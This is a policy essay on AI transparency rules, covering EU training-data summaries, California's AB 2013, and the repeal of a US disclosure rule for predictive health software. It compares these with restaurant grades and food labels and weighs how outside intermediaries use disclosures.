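The first evidence shows poor compliance with the AI Act's requirement to publish summaries of training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, developers' legal pages, model cards and technical reports for these summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what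 the law required.

The search turned up four summaries and a similar Microsoft document that did not mention the Act. The researchers scored each against up to 242 questions. They graded "transparency", meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and accurate, and "usefulness", meaning whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
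|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public datasets by stating that it follows the laws on personal data. The developers that did well had the least to lose from disclosure. Apertus already publishes its data, and Bria says it trains only on licensed images, for which the template requires few details. Voluntary disclosure tends to produce this pattern, and the summaries were still close to voluntary in January 2026 because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

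The search was incomplete, since it missed Adobe's summary for Firefly, which is dated 2025. But the researchers are unlikely to have overlooked summaries from all six of the best-known developers. The AI Office's letters suggest that some companies had still published nothing by late August.

In California, developers complied sooner but disclosed little. Shen and colleagues read the first statements under AB 2013. OpenAI's short document listed "publicly available data", data from partners, and information from users and trainers. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright,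 or to change how anyone trains a model.

A builder choosing between GPT and Gemini would learn almost nothing from these statements, because either could describe nearly any large language model. Anthropic's longer statement might help a lawyer draft questions for a contract negotiation.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will, and that competitors would gain more from the disclosures than consumers. That last argument is stronger against a detailed law than against the one California passed. A rival could hardly copy GPT from the statement that OpenAI uses public data.

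*MÖVE* provides a wider check, since its criteria come from the EU code. It examined 39 models, and only seven had full documentation of how their developers selected and cleaned the data. The developers of about half the models said nothing about keeping unsuitable material out. *MÖVE* also found that a fine-tuned model may keep the abilities of its base model but lose the base model's documentation.

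None of these studies observed a builder using the documents to choose, reject or retrain a model. The closest thing to evidence of actual use comes from American hospitals, and the government cited it as a reason to abolish the requirement.

### The rule on predictive health software

American hospitals need certified records software to take part fully in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it worked, and its known risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. Many of these tools are much simpler than foundation models, but a hospital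 that buys one, like a builder who uses a foundation model, depends on something that somebody else trained.

In December 2025, the federal office that wrote the rule proposed removing it. In the proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025) reported hearing from software developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical knowledge to read the information during care. It said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had used any of it, or that the rule had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm. The office also wanted to follow a presidential order against barriers to American leadership in AI.

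The evidence on use is weaker than it appears. Hospitals don't normally publish the minutes of the committees that approve software, so one would expect no public evidence even if those committees read the information closely. The rule had also been in force for less than a year. The reports that clinicians ignored the information came from developers, who had to pay to provide it. The office could have asked the developers for records of how often users opened the relevant pages, which would have been much more informative.

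Still, the developers are probably right about clinicians, since a doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis won't stop to study how the alert was validated. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), and some argued that the people who actually read the information were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. The California Attorney General (2026) also objected, comparing the information to a nutrition label.

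The office finalised the change in October 2026, and the requirement ends in late December. Critics had more success against other parts of the proposal. The office had wanted to abolish 34 of the 60 certification criteria but abolished 14, a retreat that Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls significant. But it kept the plan to drop the AI information. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, a figure that doesn't separate out the cost of the AI information.

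Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A big hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone to write the clause. Small hospitals gained the most from a rule that applied to everybody. The next few years could be a good test of market pressure. If developers keep supplying the information after December, customers must want it more than the office believed.

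### Why restaurant grades work better, if they work

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose afterwards, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants did not explain all of the improvement, so the restaurants themselves seem to have become cleaner.

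A restaurant's inspection grade, posted in the window, is about as easy to use as information can be. An inspector, rather than the restaurant, awards one letter on a scale that every restaurant shares, and customers see it while deciding where to eat. They also bear the harm if they ignore it.

| | Simple | Comparable | Present at the moment of choice | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grade | One letter | Same scale for every restaurant | In the window | An inspector |
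| EU training summary | Six-page form | Same form, uneven answers | Often hard to find | The AI Office, since August 2026 |
| California data summary | Short but vague | No standard format | On the developer's website | No agency in particular |

Under the AI Act, the summary should appear alongside the model, but Blankvoort and colleagues had to search for the summaries. Bria's was a file on Google Drive linked from a compliance page. The information required by the health-software rule was easy to find in the software, but the hospital had already bought the tool by the time a clinician saw it.

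A single safety grade for a foundation model would make little sense, because the same model may be fine for furniture refunds and dangerous in an intensive care unit. But some individual facts could be displayed simply, such as which base model a model came from or whether its developer has published a training summary. Hugging Face already has places for the base model and training datasets on each model's page, where builders choose models, but filling them in is mostly voluntary. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that of 1.9 million models on the site, 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the models without a base-model label were trained from scratch, so the 29.6% figure understates how many publishers were open about their model's origin. The low figure for training datasets is harder to excuse, since every model has training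 data.

Even restaurant grades may be less effective than their reputation suggests. Daniel Ho, a law professor and one of Shen's co-authors, found in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its score at the next inspection. He also found that grading drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. In 2019 he and two colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They attributed the fall in food poisoning to the end of a salmonella outbreak in southern California.

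The later study casts doubt on the health benefit, but less on the finding that restaurants responded to the grades. Restaurants can respond by pressing inspectors for an A, however, as well as by cleaning the kitchen. Anyone assigning simple grades to AI models would face the same pressure from developers, who are far richer than restaurants.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue that mandated disclosure fails in many fields because people neither read nor understand the disclosures. Home buyers, for example, can face about fifty disclosure forms for a federal loan. Shen and colleagues apply this argument to AI training data and identify three points at which a disclosure law can fail.

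The information these laws require may not serve their purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs to search the dataset or have someone search it for her, and neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act provides for either. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after reviewing a larger set of policies. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, and a bill in the US Congress would require regular public records of data use. An itemised list would help the novelist a lot, but it would not show how much her book had influenced the model's answers.

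Even a well-designed disclosure rule needs enforcement, and American food labels, which advocates of AI "nutrition labels" often take as their model, are a discouraging precedent. When regulators took random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can check a vitamin claim, but without access to a developer's training data, it is usually impossible to check whether the developer has listed all of it.

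A weak penalty can also make it sensible for a developer not to disclose. A developer that admits in its AB 2013 summary to using pirated books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion. If an honest summary raised the chance of a settlement that size by one in 600,000, the expected cost would equal the $2,500 maximum penalty for one violation. The real penalty could be higher, because a court might count many violations and the attorney general could get an order forcing the company to publish. But the comparison helps explain why developers write summaries that comply with the law without admitting anything.

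Finally, the information may not change anyone's conduct, perhaps because every strong model was trained on much of the internet. Companies may also respond to a rule in ways lawmakers didn't want. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, some producers added sesame to their products because declaring it was easier than guaranteeing its absence. An AI developer could declare that its data "may include" everything, as Google's statement nearly does.

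### Readers who aren't buyers

These objections are strong against the claim that disclosure will work through consumers, but weaker against disclosure in general, because regulators, journalists and researchers can still use a document that no customer reads. Shen and colleagues accept this and recommend writing the rules for such intermediaries. Their own work is an example, since a buyer can learn more from their comparison of three AB 2013 statements than from the statements themselves.

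A single outside group can uncover how an AI system is performing. Medicare is running a trial in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the government's records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved without telling the public. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so staff approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The companies earn part of their pay from savings on refused treatments, so they had little reason to disclose this voluntarily.

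Those figures come from using the system on real patients, so no model card would have contained them. The government had them because it was the customer and kept records, and the public got them through a law that opens government records to anyone who asks. A company that found the same fault in a supplier's model would have no duty to tell the supplier's other customers.

Intermediaries can't do much with vague documents, no matter how many intermediaries read them. A journalist can report that OpenAI uses "publicly available data", but that isn't news. Reporters, not an official summary, revealed that Firefly's training data included Midjourney pictures. Intermediaries also need some power over the developer. Researchers can embarrass a company, but that embarrassment may matter less to xAI than to IBM. The AI Office can demand the underlying documents, inspect the model and order changes.

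Most of what the Office learns this way will stay confidential, so builders won't find out from the Office which of two models resists attackers better or what a developer's own tests found. But if the Office makes a developer fix a dangerous fault, every product built on that model becomes safer.
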